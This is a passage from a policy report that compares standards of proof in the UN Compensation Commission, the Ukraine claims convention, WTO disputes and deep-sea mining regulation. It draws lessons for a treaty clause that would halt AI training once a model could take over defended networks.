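The United Nations Compensation Commission, which the Security Council created in 1991 after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, received about 2.7 million claims. The Council had already declared Iraq liable for the losses it caused, so the Commission had to decide only whether the invasion had harmed each claimant and how much to award. *Evidentiary Standards of the UN Compensation Commission* (Karnaukh and Khutor, 2024) identifies three levels of proof in the Commission's practice.

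People who had fled Iraq or Kuwait, suffered a serious injury or lost a close relative could claim small fixed sums by proving what had happened, without proving the value of their loss. For other individual losses of up to $100,000, claimants had to supply the "reasonable minimum" of evidence appropriate to their circumstances. Companies, governments and individuals with larger claims needed documents and other evidence sufficient to prove the amount.

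Karnaukh and Khutor say the standards differed because the Commission wanted to pay the most urgent claims first. They also stress how hard it is to collect evidence during a war or an occupation. The Commission helped claimants by developing presumptions, which let it accept some facts without individual proof.

Larger claims needed stronger evidence because they justified the cost of verification. Spending $5,000 to verify a $2,500 claim would be absurd, but $5,000 is trivial when $25 million is at stake. The break-even formula does not explain the difference, because it depends only on the ratio between the losses from the two kinds of error. If the Commission wrongly paid a $2,500 claim, Iraq lost $2,500, and if it wrongly refused the claim, the claimant lost the same amount. With a $25 million claim, both losses are 10,000 times as large, so their ratio is the same and the threshold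 stays at 50%. A refugee may also need $2,500 far more than a government does, which is a separate argument for leniency with small claims.

This reasoning applies only partly to AI. A panel could sensibly spend more on testing before a long halt than before a short one, but delaying compensation is rarely as dangerous as delaying a halt to a model that can attack networks.

The Commission's requirements also dealt mainly with the evidence a claimant had to submit, not with how convinced a panel had to be. Two panel members could agree that a receipt and a witness statement were the reasonable minimum and still disagree about whether they showed that the loss had more likely than not occurred. The commission that Eritrea and Ethiopia created in 2000, after their border war, did set standards of proof. It required "clear and convincing evidence" that a state had broken the law and accepted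 less rigorous proof of the amount of damage. But the commissioners chose those standards themselves, because the treaty did not include them.

The UN Compensation Commission's requirements also came from outside its founding instrument. Its Governing Council, which had the same members as the Security Council, adopted them in 1992, and Iraq, which had to pay, had no vote.

### The Ukraine convention leaves the standard for later

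The Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025) follows a similar approach. The planned commission will decide claims for damage that Russia has caused by unlawful acts in or against Ukraine since 24 February 2022. It will treat Russia as responsible under international law for that damage. Panels of three commissioners will establish whether each claim is "substantiated", but the Convention does not define the word or set a standard of proof.

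It leaves "standards and requirements for evidence" to a Council of nine to fifteen member states or regional organizations such as the European Union. The Council must try to reach consensus, but if that fails it can adopt the rules by two-thirds of the votes cast. The Assembly of all members must then approve them, also by two-thirds.

The drafters saw that the parties to the conflict should not set the standard for their own claims. If Ukraine or Russia sits on the Council, it must abstain from votes on evidence, the valuation of damage and compensation. This restriction does not apply in the Assembly, so Ukraine could vote there to approve the rules under which panels will judge its claims. However, each member has only one vote, which would seldom decide a two-thirds majority.

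Nobody can adopt the rules until the Convention enters into force, which requires 25 ratifications and enough funding from the states that ratify. The Council of Europe reports that ten states and the European Union had ratified it by 6 October 2026. The Register of Damage, which collects claims for the future commission, has received more than 150,000 claims. It checks whether claims are eligible but does not judge their merits. Claimants are therefore submitting evidence without knowing what standard the commission will apply to it.

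There are good reasons for the delay. The negotiators could not know what records people in bombed or occupied towns would be able to produce, and the Council can design its rules around the claims that have arrived. If the rules prove too strict, the Council can revise them by the same two-thirds votes, whereas an amendment to the Convention would need ratification by every member.

The Ukraine commission's standard of proof is less secure than the ones in the Rome Statute, because a two-thirds majority could raise or lower it, as long as panels still had to find claims "substantiated". The members of the International Criminal Court can also amend its Rules of Procedure and Evidence by a two-thirds majority, but the rules must be consistent with the Statute, which prevails in any conflict. The members could not use a rule change to make "reasonable grounds" mean proof beyond reasonable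 doubt.

Correcting a panel's mistakes would also be harder than in the Bashir case. Panels must give reasons for their recommendations, and the Council can send a recommendation back, but only on grounds that the later rules will define. In exceptional cases a review panel or the Assembly can step in. After that the decision is final, with no appeal to an outside court. Members who disagree about what the Convention means must negotiate or use other peaceful means. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that this is inadequate and that the Convention should have provided for an international court or binding arbitration.

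Leaving the standard to later rules would be riskier in an AI treaty than in the Ukraine commission. The commission starts from the position that Russia is responsible, and its members other than Russia do not have to fund the awards, so most of those voting on the evidence rules have no money at stake. States voting on the evidence needed for an AI halt might already know which countries' models were closest to the trigger, and those countries' governments would have a strong incentive to press for a standard that the evidence about their models would not meet.

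## The World Trade Organization: how tribunals read evidentiary wording that states had bargained for

Governments negotiated the wording about evidence in the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which began work in 1995, and then argued for years over how its tribunals read it. A panel, usually of three trade specialists, hears each dispute first. Until 2019, either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, where three of the seven members heard each case. Two of the texts these tribunals interpreted bear on trigger clauses. One sets out how much scientific evidence a government needs for a health measure, and the other sets out how far panels should defer to national authorities in disputes over unfairly cheap imports.

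### "Sufficient scientific evidence"

The WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement) covers rules on food safety and on animal and plant health. Governments can use such rules to keep out foreign competitors, so Article 2.2 forbids them to maintain a measure "without sufficient scientific evidence", and Article 5.1 requires them to base their measures on a risk assessment. As an exception, Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally on the information it has when the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.

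The agreement does not define "sufficient". The word works somewhat like a standard of proof, but the government applies it first, and a panel checks the result only if another member complains. The Appellate Body worked out what the word required in a series of disputes about beef and fruit.

In the 1980s the European Communities (EC), now the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada, whose farmers used six of these hormones, challenged the ban. In *EC–Hormones* (1998) the Appellate Body held that a risk assessment must "reasonably support" the measure. This standard was lenient in some respects, because a government could rely on a minority opinion from respected scientists and did not have to show that the risk reached any minimum size. The Appellate Body added that panels should bear in mind that responsible governments act cautiously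 when people might die.

The EC lost anyway. Most of its studies dealt with the cancer risk from hormones in general, not from residues in the meat of treated cattle. One expert, George Lucier, had told the panel that about 110,000 of every million women would develop breast cancer, and that perhaps one of those cases would come from such meat. The Appellate Body found this insufficient because Lucier had not studied these residues himself, and a single opinion of this kind could not outweigh the contrary studies. It did not object to how small the risk was. A government may therefore decide for itself how bad a needless ban would be compared with a missed danger, and may tolerate almost no risk, but it needs evidence about the particular risk it wants to prevent.

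*Japan–Apples* (2003) concerned fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. Japan accepted American apples only from disease-free orchards with a 500-metre buffer zone and three inspections a year. An imported apple could start an outbreak only if it carried bacteria that survived storage and shipping and spread to a tree in Japan. After consulting experts, the panel found that ripe apples without symptoms posed a negligible risk. It considered Japan's requirements "clearly disproportionate" to that risk and concluded that the evidence for them was insufficient. The Appellate Body agreed. After this ruling, whether evidence was sufficient depended partly on how severe the measure was, so the same studies might justify inspecting the fruit but not requiring a 500-metre buffer zone.

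Japan argued in the alternative that if the evidence was insufficient, Article 5.7 must allow a provisional measure. The Appellate Body replied that evidence is insufficient under that article only when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, and that scientific uncertainty alone is not enough. Researchers and growers had accumulated some 200 years of studies and experience of fire blight, so Japan could assess the risk, even if the result did not support its measure. The judges added that even a large body of research might be insufficient if it had produced no reliable results.

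The EC kept its hormones ban, and the United States and Canada retaliated, with the WTO's permission, against European trade worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million a year. In 2003 the EC cited new studies, made the ban permanent for one hormone and provisional for the other five, and argued that the retaliation should end. The panel in *US/Canada–Continued Suspension* found that the evidence on the five was not insufficient. International experts had already assessed those hormones, and the panel required a "critical mass" of new evidence before it would reopen the question.

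The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding in 2008. It held that a government could act provisionally if new evidence from a qualified and respected source cast doubt on the earlier conclusions, even where an international standard already existed. It also told panels to ask whether the government's science was respectable, its reasoning was coherent and the results supported the measure, rather than decide which risk assessment was correct. But the Appellate Body could not complete the analysis, partly because two of the panel's experts had helped to write the international assessments that the EC was disputing. After twelve years of litigation, no tribunal had decided whether the revised ban was lawful. The governments eventually settled the dispute with a quota for high-quality beef from North American farmers.

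Gruszczynski, in *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement*, considers the Appellate Body's approach broadly faithful to the text but questions its test for when evidence is sufficient. In *Japan–Apples*, Japan had the awkward task of showing that the science was insufficient. *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?* treats this as an apparent paradox, since a government must produce evidence that there is not enough evidence. The paradox is milder if the government only has to point to a gap, such as a test that nobody has run.

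### After acting provisionally

A government that relies on Article 5.7 must seek the information needed for a more objective risk assessment and must review the measure within a reasonable period. If it does neither, it loses the protection of the exception.

The length of a reasonable period depends on how hard the missing information is to get. Japan once required separate quarantine tests for each variety of certain fruits. Its duty to review this rule had existed only since 1995, but in *Japan–Agricultural Products II* (1999) the Appellate Body held that Japan had already taken too long, because the information would have been fairly easy to collect. In *Continued Suspension* it added that a government must make its best efforts to fill the gaps but need not guarantee results. A provisional measure can presumably last for years if the government keeps doing honest research that fails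 to settle the question, but not if it stops doing that research.

The distinction between missing and inconclusive evidence would matter under the network clause, where the panel's estimate is 65%. If nobody has tested the model against live defenders, the panel can't properly assess a central part of the risk, and a clause modelled on Article 5.7 would allow a provisional halt while testers filled the gap. If testers have already run every feasible test and the estimate is still 65%, the evidence permits an assessment but is inconclusive, and under *Japan–Apples* the exception would no longer apply. Further testing could therefore remove the grounds for a halt even if the probability stayed the same.

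### The bargain over Article 17.6

In *EC–Hormones* the EC also asked for more deference to its reading of the science, based on a rule in the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement. The Appellate Body refused because the members had written that rule only for dumping disputes.

A company dumps a product when it exports the product for less than it charges at home. If this injures competitors in the importing country, that country's government may charge an extra duty to make up the difference. In the United States, the Department of Commerce investigates and calculates the difference, known as the dumping margin. The exporting country can then challenge the result at the WTO.

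Article 17.6 sets the panel's standard of review for such a challenge. It doesn't set a standard of proof, which would settle how sure Commerce must be that an exporter dumped its goods. If Commerce established the facts properly and evaluated them objectively, the panel must accept its conclusion, even if the panel might have decided differently. The panel must interpret the agreement by the customary rules of international law, but if a provision "admits of more than one permissible interpretation", it must uphold a measure that rests on any of them.

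The United States pressed for this deference during the Uruguay Round, the 1986 to 1994 negotiations that created the WTO. The part about facts was relatively uncontroversial, according to *The Standard of Review in Anti-Dumping Disputes: An Un-American View* (Kuijper, 2017). The part about law was more contested. American negotiators originally proposed only the sentence on permissible interpretations, which came from *Chevron*, a 1984 case in which the US Supreme Court told judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In the final text, the sentence about customary rules comes first.

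Most other countries, especially developing ones, wanted panels to have broad powers of review because they believed governments were abusing anti-dumping duties to protect domestic industries (Akakwam 2015, *The Standard of Review in the 1994 Antidumping Code*). These countries saw strong panels as a check on the wide discretion that the rules already gave national authorities.

The compromise gave each side a sentence to emphasize. In its statement to Congress, which the International Trade Administration reproduces, the US government promised that the standard would keep panels from "second-guessing" American decisions. Countries that wanted stronger panels could point to the preceding sentence, which invokes the customary rules of treaty interpretation. Under those rules, an interpreter works out a treaty's meaning from its wording, context and purpose, and opponents of deference could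 expect that method to produce a single answer in nearly every case.

### Zeroing

The conflict between the two sentences became acute in disputes over *zeroing*, a way of calculating dumping margins. The invented example below compares three sales of one product.

| Sale | Price at home | Price in the US | Difference | Difference with zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $80 | $20 | $20 |
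| 2 | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $120 | −$20 | $0 |
| Total | $300 | $300 | $0 | $20 |

The exporter charges the same average price in both countries. Without zeroing, the expensive sale cancels out the cheap one and the margin is zero. With zeroing, Commerce counts the expensive sale as zero instead of −$20, so the margin is $20 on exports of $300, or 6.7%. Authorities must drop a case if the margin is below 2%, so in this example Commerce can impose a duty only if it uses zeroing.

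The Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention zeroing. It normally lets authorities compare either average home prices with average export prices or individual home sales with individual export sales. As an exception, meant for dumping aimed at particular buyers, regions or periods, it lets them compare average home prices with individual export sales.

The Appellate Body first ruled against zeroing in 2001, in India's case against European duties on bed linen. In *US–Softwood Lumber V* (2004), it extended the ruling to the United States, relying on the requirement that a comparison of averages cover "all comparable export transactions". Hart and Murrill (2021) report in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, written for the US Congress, that Commerce then recalculated the lumber duties by comparing individual sales, a method to which that phrase does not apply, and used zeroing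 again. A panel accepted this in April 2006, but the Appellate Body reversed the panel four months later, partly because it thought it illogical for the two normal methods to give systematically different results.

Panels kept disagreeing with the WTO Appellate Body. In *US–Stainless Steel (Mexico)*, a panel openly declined to follow the Appellate Body's earlier rulings. The Appellate Body reversed that decision in 2008 and held that panels needed "cogent reasons" to depart from its interpretations.

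The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) argued against these rulings in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). It lists five panel reports that found most forms of zeroing compatible with the agreements. The Appellate Body had overturned four of them. The fifth, an April 2019 report on Canadian lumber, remained unadopted, as *United States—Anti-Dumping Measures Applying Differential Pricing Methodology to Softwood Lumber* (2020) records. USTR also points out that the agreement expressly allows a system in which customs officers charge duty on each shipment priced below a set level, without credit for shipments priced above it. This can produce the same result as zeroing.

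### Did the Appellate Body ignore the bargain?

Critics complained about Article 17.6 before most of the zeroing rulings. In 2002 the American legal scholar Daniel Tarullo found it hard to identify any issue on which the special standard had changed the outcome. Opinio Juris' *The WTO Appellate Body and International Judicial Deference* (2006), which quotes Tarullo, attributes this to the customary rules of treaty interpretation, which are structured to lead an interpreter towards one best reading. Congress was also concerned, and in the Trade Act of 2002 it told American negotiators to seek more deference to national agencies. GAO, which audits for Congress, examined the standard of review at a member's request in *World Trade Organization* (2003).

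The main legal dispute is about what "permissible" means. In *US–Continued Zeroing* (2009), the Appellate Body accepted that the customary rules of interpretation might allow a range of meanings, but not contradictory ones. It read the agreement as prohibiting zeroing, so an interpretation that allowed zeroing could not be permissible. USTR replied that the sentence would then have no function, because a government needs deference only when one reading would prohibit its measure and another would allow it.

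USTR has the stronger argument on this point. The repeated disagreement among panels is also evidence that the text was open to more than one reading. One of the three judges in the 2009 case wrote separately that both sides had arguments of substance, but that the debate had to end. The need to end a debate is a good reason for a court to settle a question, but it is an odd reason to reject an interpretation when the clause protects every permissible reading.

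The Appellate Body may still have been right about zeroing. The agreement requires a "fair comparison" between home and export prices, which is hard to reconcile with a method that finds dumping when average prices are identical. The negotiators also put the customary rules first, so the judges could reasonably think they had to finish interpreting before they considered deference. With too much deference, each country could apply its own version of a common agreement, as the developing countries had feared.

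Defenders also reject the wider charge that the judges exceeded their powers. In a 2016 letter that Hart and Murrill cite, former members of the Appellate Body wrote that a government's disagreement with a ruling did not show that the judges had exceeded their mandate. *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), a comment to reporters, called the American report "sophomoric" and accused the United States of chronically breaking WTO rules. Hart and Murrill note that some of the Appellate Body's freer readings helped the United States. For example, it let investigators measure subsidies against foreign prices when the subsidizing government distorts domestic prices, although the text refers to conditions in that government's country.

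Later events complicated both positions. In 2022, arbitrators hearing an appeal between Colombia and the European Union over frozen fries concluded that a permissible interpretation need not be the "correct" or "final" one. They were applying the same sentence as the Appellate Body, but their conclusion is much closer to the American view. Two years later, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that a reading of a statute is permissible only if it is the best one. American critics say the Appellate Body treated the Anti-Dumping Agreement in roughly the same way.

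### How one member stopped the appeals

WTO members appoint Appellate Body judges by consensus, so a single objection can keep a seat empty. The United States began to use this power under President Obama. In 2011 it declined to support a second term for its own former nominee, Jennifer Hillman. In 2014 it opposed a Kenyan candidate, and in 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, complaining of "abstract discussions" in his rulings. The other members still filled the seats. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment, and from 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body had fewer than the three members it needed to hear an appeal.

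Zeroing was only one of USTR's complaints about the Appellate Body. It also objected that judges missed their 90-day deadline, finished cases after their terms had ended, reviewed facts, treated their own rulings as precedent and made it harder to act against Chinese state subsidies. No one can say whether the Appellate Body would have survived if it had allowed zeroing. But Hart and Murrill call zeroing one of USTR's longest-running conflicts with it, and USTR maintains that Article 17.6 was key to the acceptance of the rest of the Anti-Dumping Agreement. In the American view, the judges had taken away a concession that the United States had obtained in return for accepting other rules.

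Governments that lose a case do not always attack the tribunal. After losing on hormones, the EC kept its ban and put up with retaliation, but when it lost on bed linen it changed its position on zeroing and later joined the complaints against the United States. In *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU was still complaining that binding two-stage dispute settlement had not been guaranteed since December 2019.

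On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The United States again refused, as it had the previous 101 proposals, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The American delegation said it had identified 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of rulings that departed from the agreements. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), it had doubted whether a reformed system was possible and described limits on the tribunals as vital to American sovereignty.

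Panels still hear cases, but a losing government can appeal to a body that has no judges. The panel's report then has no binding force unless both sides agree to accept it, and the WTO can't authorize retaliation. The United States made such an appeal in February 2026, after losing a case about tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that at the same meeting the United States blocked the 95th proposal to appoint judges. The European Union and other members, but not the United States, have set up an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals between them, as they did in the frozen fries case.

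### Consequences for a trigger clause

The zeroing dispute shows that negotiators can get a sentence into a treaty and still gain little from it if the people who interpret the treaty approach it differently. In the frozen fries award, new arbitrators gave the same sentence more force. But Article 17.6 is about deference, and the zeroing dispute was about law rather than facts, so it can't show how a panel would apply a phrase such as "clear and convincing evidence".

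The United States also relied on a general rule of deference to protect zeroing. A sentence allowing the practice would have been much harder to interpret away, although other countries might never have agreed to it. A government negotiating the network clause might likewise insist on a 75% standard because it fears that panels will give too much weight to simulations. It would be safer to write into the treaty that successful attacks on simulated networks without live defenders are not enough on their own. Otherwise a panel could apply the 75% standard and still decide that the simulations met it.

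WTO members can lawfully correct the Appellate Body by adopting an official interpretation of an agreement with a three-quarters majority. The United States had little chance of winning that majority for an interpretation that allowed zeroing, because the resulting duties had fallen on so many other members' exports. It could, however, veto appointments to the Appellate Body without any other member's support.

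A similar veto in an AI treaty could do more damage. Since a halt begins only when the expert panel makes a finding, a state that kept the panel's seats empty could prevent a halt without disputing any test results. The treaty could have members appointed by majority vote or let them serve until they are replaced. It would need to state the second rule explicitly, because one of the American complaints was that judges whose terms had expired were still deciding cases. Even then, a government that felt cheated could leave the treaty. If the most capable models were being developed in that country, the remaining members would have no power to halt the training that worried them most.

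## Deep-sea mining: "substantial evidence" of serious harm as a ground for refusing an activity

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) is a closer model for an AI trigger clause than trade law, because it lets an international body refuse a risky activity before it begins. The Convention puts seabed minerals beyond national waters under the International Seabed Authority, whose members are the states that have joined the Convention. Companies mainly want the potato-sized nodules on the Pacific floor, which contain manganese, nickel and cobalt, but nobody has yet mined them commercially.

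### Closing areas and stopping work

Under Article 162(2)(x), the Authority's Council must disapprove areas for mining where "substantial evidence indicates the risk of serious harm to the marine environment". For operations already under way, Article 162(2)(w) requires the Council to issue emergency orders to prevent serious harm, including orders to suspend work, but doesn't mention evidence. Perhaps the negotiators wanted the Council to act on weaker evidence in an emergency, but the wording doesn't confirm this.

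An expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, can recommend either step. It also reviews applications to mine. If it recommends approval, the Council can reject the application only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its chambers, which represent different interests. Suppose all 36 Council members vote, and 20 of them consider the evidence of serious harm substantial. They are four votes short, so the application succeeds because of the voting rule, even though most members think the standard of proof has been met.

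Critics doubt that the Commission is equipped for this work. Most of its members have been lawyers and geologists, with few specialists in marine ecology. It usually meets for about four weeks a year, in closed session. The Authority has no separate scientific committee.

The Council appears never to have used either power. *A Pause or Moratorium for Deep Seabed Mining in the Area* (Singh, Jaeckel and Ardron, 2025) discusses disapproving areas only as something the Council could do. The nearest precedent it describes is an environmental plan for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich region between Hawaii and Mexico, which closed parts of the zone to future mining applications. The Council adopted that plan as a planning policy, so the plan doesn't show how much evidence counts as "substantial".

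### How much evidence is substantial?

The Convention does not define "substantial evidence", nor does it adopt the meaning American courts give the phrase when they review the findings of government agencies. In those cases, it means evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate, which may be less than a balance of probabilities.

"Substantial" could also describe the amount of research rather than the strength of the conclusion. Suppose ecologists think a mine would probably wipe out several species, but they have data from only two research cruises. If "substantial" means plentiful, that evidence may not be enough to refuse the mine, and the least-studied areas will be the hardest to protect. By contrast, a government can rely on the WTO's rule on provisional health measures only when the evidence is insufficient. The Authority also depends on applicants for much of its information,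 so a company that surveys its site lightly is less likely to find evidence that would close the site to mining.

In January 2017 the Authority published draft rules that defined "substantial evidence" as the best available scientific evidence, from which qualified experts could reasonably conclude, with "reasonable scientific confidence", that there was a risk of serious harm. The Duke Environmental Law & Policy Clinic (2017) objected that this described the type of evidence but not how much of it was required. It also recalled that some participants at a 2016 workshop had called the threshold "very high", given how little anyone knows about the deep sea.

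The clinic proposed adding that reasonable confidence could involve considerable uncertainty, and that this uncertainty would not show that the Authority had failed to meet the standard. A mining company could then no longer defeat a closure just by pointing to gaps in the science. But the clinic's wording also set no probability threshold, so one Council member could still act on a 20% chance of serious harm while another waited for 60%.

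It also found a problem unrelated to the standard of proof. The draft barred mining in an area if the Council had disapproved the area on substantial evidence *and* a separate environmental plan had excluded it. The clinic asked for "and" to be changed to "or". Under the original wording, even conclusive proof of serious harm might not have been enough to prevent mining there.

Suppose the network clause required a halt when "substantial evidence indicates a risk" that a model can take over a defended company network. Two panel members could agree that the probability is 65%, which is plainly a risk, and still disagree about the halt. One could call dozens of successful attacks on simulated networks substantial evidence, while the other could reply that no number of attacks on networks without live defenders would be substantial evidence.

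### The contest over "serious harm"

Mining contractors and environmental groups concentrated on the other undefined term, "serious harm". An early version of Article 162 referred to "irreparable harm to a unique environment". In 1979 the negotiators accepted a United States proposal to replace this with "serious harm to the marine environment", so the harm does not have to be permanent. The change probably seemed unlikely to stop much mining, because people then thought the deep seabed was almost lifeless.

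Biologists have since found abundant life there. The Duke clinic cites studies of areas targeted for mining where half the species lived only on the nodules, which take millions of years to form. If removing the nodules counts as serious harm, nobody can mine them.

Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, told the Authority in 2018 that the definition of serious harm must not be usable "to prevent the very act of exploitation from being approved". Contractors asked the Authority to measure damage against the whole Clarion-Clipperton Zone, which covers 4.5 million square kilometres. They also wanted only "unlawful" harm to stop a mine, meaning harm that went beyond what the approved plan had foreseen or resulted from a wrongful act.

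Environmental groups wanted a definition like the one in the UN's guidelines for deep-sea fishing, under which an impact is significant if, for example, it leaves a population unable to replace itself. They also asked for measurable limits and for decisions based on the best available science. The drafts went back and forth:

| Draft | Meaning of "serious harm" |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | A "significant adverse change", explained by a list of kinds of damage |
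| August 2017 | Any effect that is more than negligible, unless the Authority has judged it acceptable |
| June 2018 | A "significant adverse change", informed by the best available scientific evidence, but without the list |
| March 2023 | An "unlawful significant adverse change" |

Environmental groups protested against the August 2017 version because it let the Authority make any harm acceptable by deciding that it was. The next draft dropped that wording and added the groups' phrase about scientific evidence. The groups probably deserve some credit for the change, although the Commission's closed meetings make this hard to confirm. The contractors had won none of their main demands by 2019, but they benefited because "significant" was left unexplained. Four years later, the word "unlawful" appeared in the text before the Council.

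If that word stays in the definition, severe damage from a mine that follows its approved plan will not meet it. The Council would have to find fault before it could act on a danger. The International Court of Justice's approach would bring the same confusion of fault with danger to an AI panel. The equivalent change to the network clause would require a halt only if the developer had broken the terms of its licence.

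### Putting a number on harm

In 2022 the Council decided to develop binding limits for toxicity, stirred-up sediment, and underwater noise and light. *An operational risk-based process to assess and avoid serious harm* (Dunstan, Hosack and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by The Metals Company, goes further and proposes a way to calculate when a mine must stop.

Their method begins with something that mining might damage, such as a species or a habitat. The regulator decides how much of it must remain. At first it assumes that mining destroys everything in the area it touches and that nothing grows back. The company can replace this assumption with better figures if monitoring supports them. The share remaining is

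R = (N − L + G) / N

where N is the original amount, L is the amount lost and G is the amount that has recovered. Mining can continue as long as R stays above the limit.

Suppose a habitat consists of 100 equal squares and half of it must remain. Under the initial assumption, the company must stop after mining 50 squares. If monitoring then shows that mining destroys only 40% of the life in a square, the company could mine all 100 and still leave 60% of the life, even with no recovery.

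Unlike Article 162(2)(x), this gives companies a reason to collect data. But the answer depends heavily on N. A mine of 10,000 square kilometres destroys half of a habitat that covers 20,000 square kilometres. If the loss is measured against the whole Clarion-Clipperton Zone, as the contractors wanted, it is about 0.2%. Dunstan and colleagues leave both N and the limit to the Authority, and they acknowledge that scientists do not know how widely the zone's species are distributed.

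The method also lacks a standard of proof. If a survey suggests that 60% of the animals survived, but the true figure could plausibly be between 20% and 80%, somebody must decide whether the company has shown enough to keep mining. A regulator can at least allow half a habitat to be mined and then check the results. That may not work for a limit on AI capabilities, because once a model can take over company networks, there may be no partial loss to observe before the full one.

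### The 2011 advisory opinion

A company needs a sponsoring state before it can work on the international seabed. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on what sponsoring states must do. It held that their duty of due diligence includes taking a precautionary approach where the scientific evidence about an activity's effects is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

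That is a much lower threshold than substantial evidence, and the Chamber did not require the potential harm to be serious. The Authority's 2017 draft borrowed the Chamber's wording but added "Serious Harm". The Duke Environmental Law & Policy Clinic wanted those words removed, because the evidence may be too weak to show how serious the harm would be.

The two thresholds can coexist because plausible indications oblige a state to take precautions, while substantial evidence obliges the Council to close an area. The precautions need not amount to a refusal. Singh and colleagues note that they must be effective and proportionate, so they might include more monitoring or a smaller trial. The two thresholds resemble the graded standards of the International Criminal Court, but they come from separate legal sources, and nobody has set out how they fit together.

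### Reversing the burden of proof

Some delegations wanted to put the burden of proof on those seeking to mine. Regulation 2(3) of the draft rules once barred mining until "scientific evidence demonstrates" that it would not cause significant and harmful changes to the marine environment. The International Seabed Authority's *Elements to be relocated from the draft regulations on exploitation* (2025) records that this text was removed from the main draft in February 2024. The Authority has kept it for policy discussions and "possible incorporation".

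Under Article 162(2)(x), an area stays open if nobody has gathered substantial evidence of a risk. Regulation 2(3) would reverse this default, so mining could not start anywhere until somebody had gathered evidence of safety. One of the options for an AI clause would make the same reversal. But "demonstrates" is no more precise than "substantial". Few people would say that a 65% chance of avoiding significant harm demonstrates safety, but delegates could argue at length about 90%.

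One alternative version would allow mining only if effective protection "can be ensured". Another adds a condition that there be progress towards the world's biodiversity targets. The same document lists rules still to be written for an environmental compensation fund, including "the standard of proof required for claims against the funds", so someone in the negotiations thought a standard of proof should be written down, at least for compensation claims.

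### The calls for a pause

A growing number of states want to delay mining by political decision. By August 2024, according to Singh and colleagues, 25 states supported a precautionary pause, including Brazil, Chile and Germany. Six more, including Canada and the United Kingdom, supported a moratorium, and France wanted a ban. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reported that more than 40 governments opposed mining for now.

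Whether the Convention permits a pause is disputed. The Authority's Secretary-General argued in the early 2020s that it did not, and opponents of a pause point to articles that call for the development of seabed resources. Pew Charitable Trusts' *In the Matter of a Proposed Moratorium or Precautionary Pause*, a 2023 opinion by a group of barristers, concludes that the Convention requires a pause, because states must ensure effective protection of the marine environment and do not yet know enough to do so. According to the opinion, this duty is stricter than a duty merely to avoid serious harm.

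Singh and colleagues suggest that Article 162(2)(x) could provide a further legal basis for a pause, since the known risks apply to seabed mining everywhere and not just at particular sites. This interprets a power to disapprove "areas" quite broadly. If the Council could use it to close the entire seabed, the articles on developing resources would have little effect. The argument for a pause is stronger when it rests on the general duty to protect the environment and the pause has conditions for ending.

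Those conditions could divide the states that support a pause. Some are waiting for better science, others for complete rules or a fair way to share the profits. If the rules were finished, some of these states might stop supporting the pause.

### Deadlock in 2026

In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors NORI, tried to speed up the process by invoking a provision that gave the Council two years to finish the mining rules. If the Council missed the deadline, it would have to consider any pending application without them. The deadline passed in July 2023, and the Council declared that commercial mining "should not be carried out" without rules. Singh and colleagues observe that Nauru's move backfired, because fear of unregulated mining led many more governments to call for a delay.

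The Council met again from 13 to 24 July 2026. It delayed the rules once more and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The Authority's annual session then ended without agreement on the rules, dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported. In November, MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026) described a continuing push for a ban, which commercial interests and major powers oppose.

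The Council must adopt the rules by consensus, so a single member that favours mining can keep out the reversed burden of proof, and one that wants a pause can hold up everything else. For now, this deadlock does more to prevent mining under the Authority than Article 162(2)(x) ever has, without anyone having to prove anything. But the protection is not secure, because Nauru's provision could still oblige the Council to rule on an application before the rules exist.

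Two contractors, NORI and its sister company Tonga Offshore Mining, have also sued the Authority, in the first contentious cases in the Seabed Disputes Chamber's history. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) covers the first orders. The cases concern the legal limits of the Authority's discretion, which would also matter to a company whose site the Council had closed.

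The United States, whose delegation proposed the words "serious harm", never joined the Convention. The Trump administration has begun its own process for authorizing mining in international waters. The Council has no vote in that process, so it could not refuse an American licence even if it found overwhelming evidence of serious harm.

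## Arms control: numerical limits, votes and notifications in place of a standard of proof

Arms-control treaties seldom state a standard of proof like the seabed convention's "substantial evidence". Governments have more often agreed on a numerical limit that instruments can measure, a vote that starts or stops an inspection, or a right for one government to restore sanctions by sending a notice. These devices spare negotiators from having to agree on how to word a standard. But governments still argued about how much evidence was enough, or who was entitled to decide, in disputes over Soviet nuclear tests, Syrian chemical attacks and Iranian uranium.

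### Estimating a nuclear test from a distance

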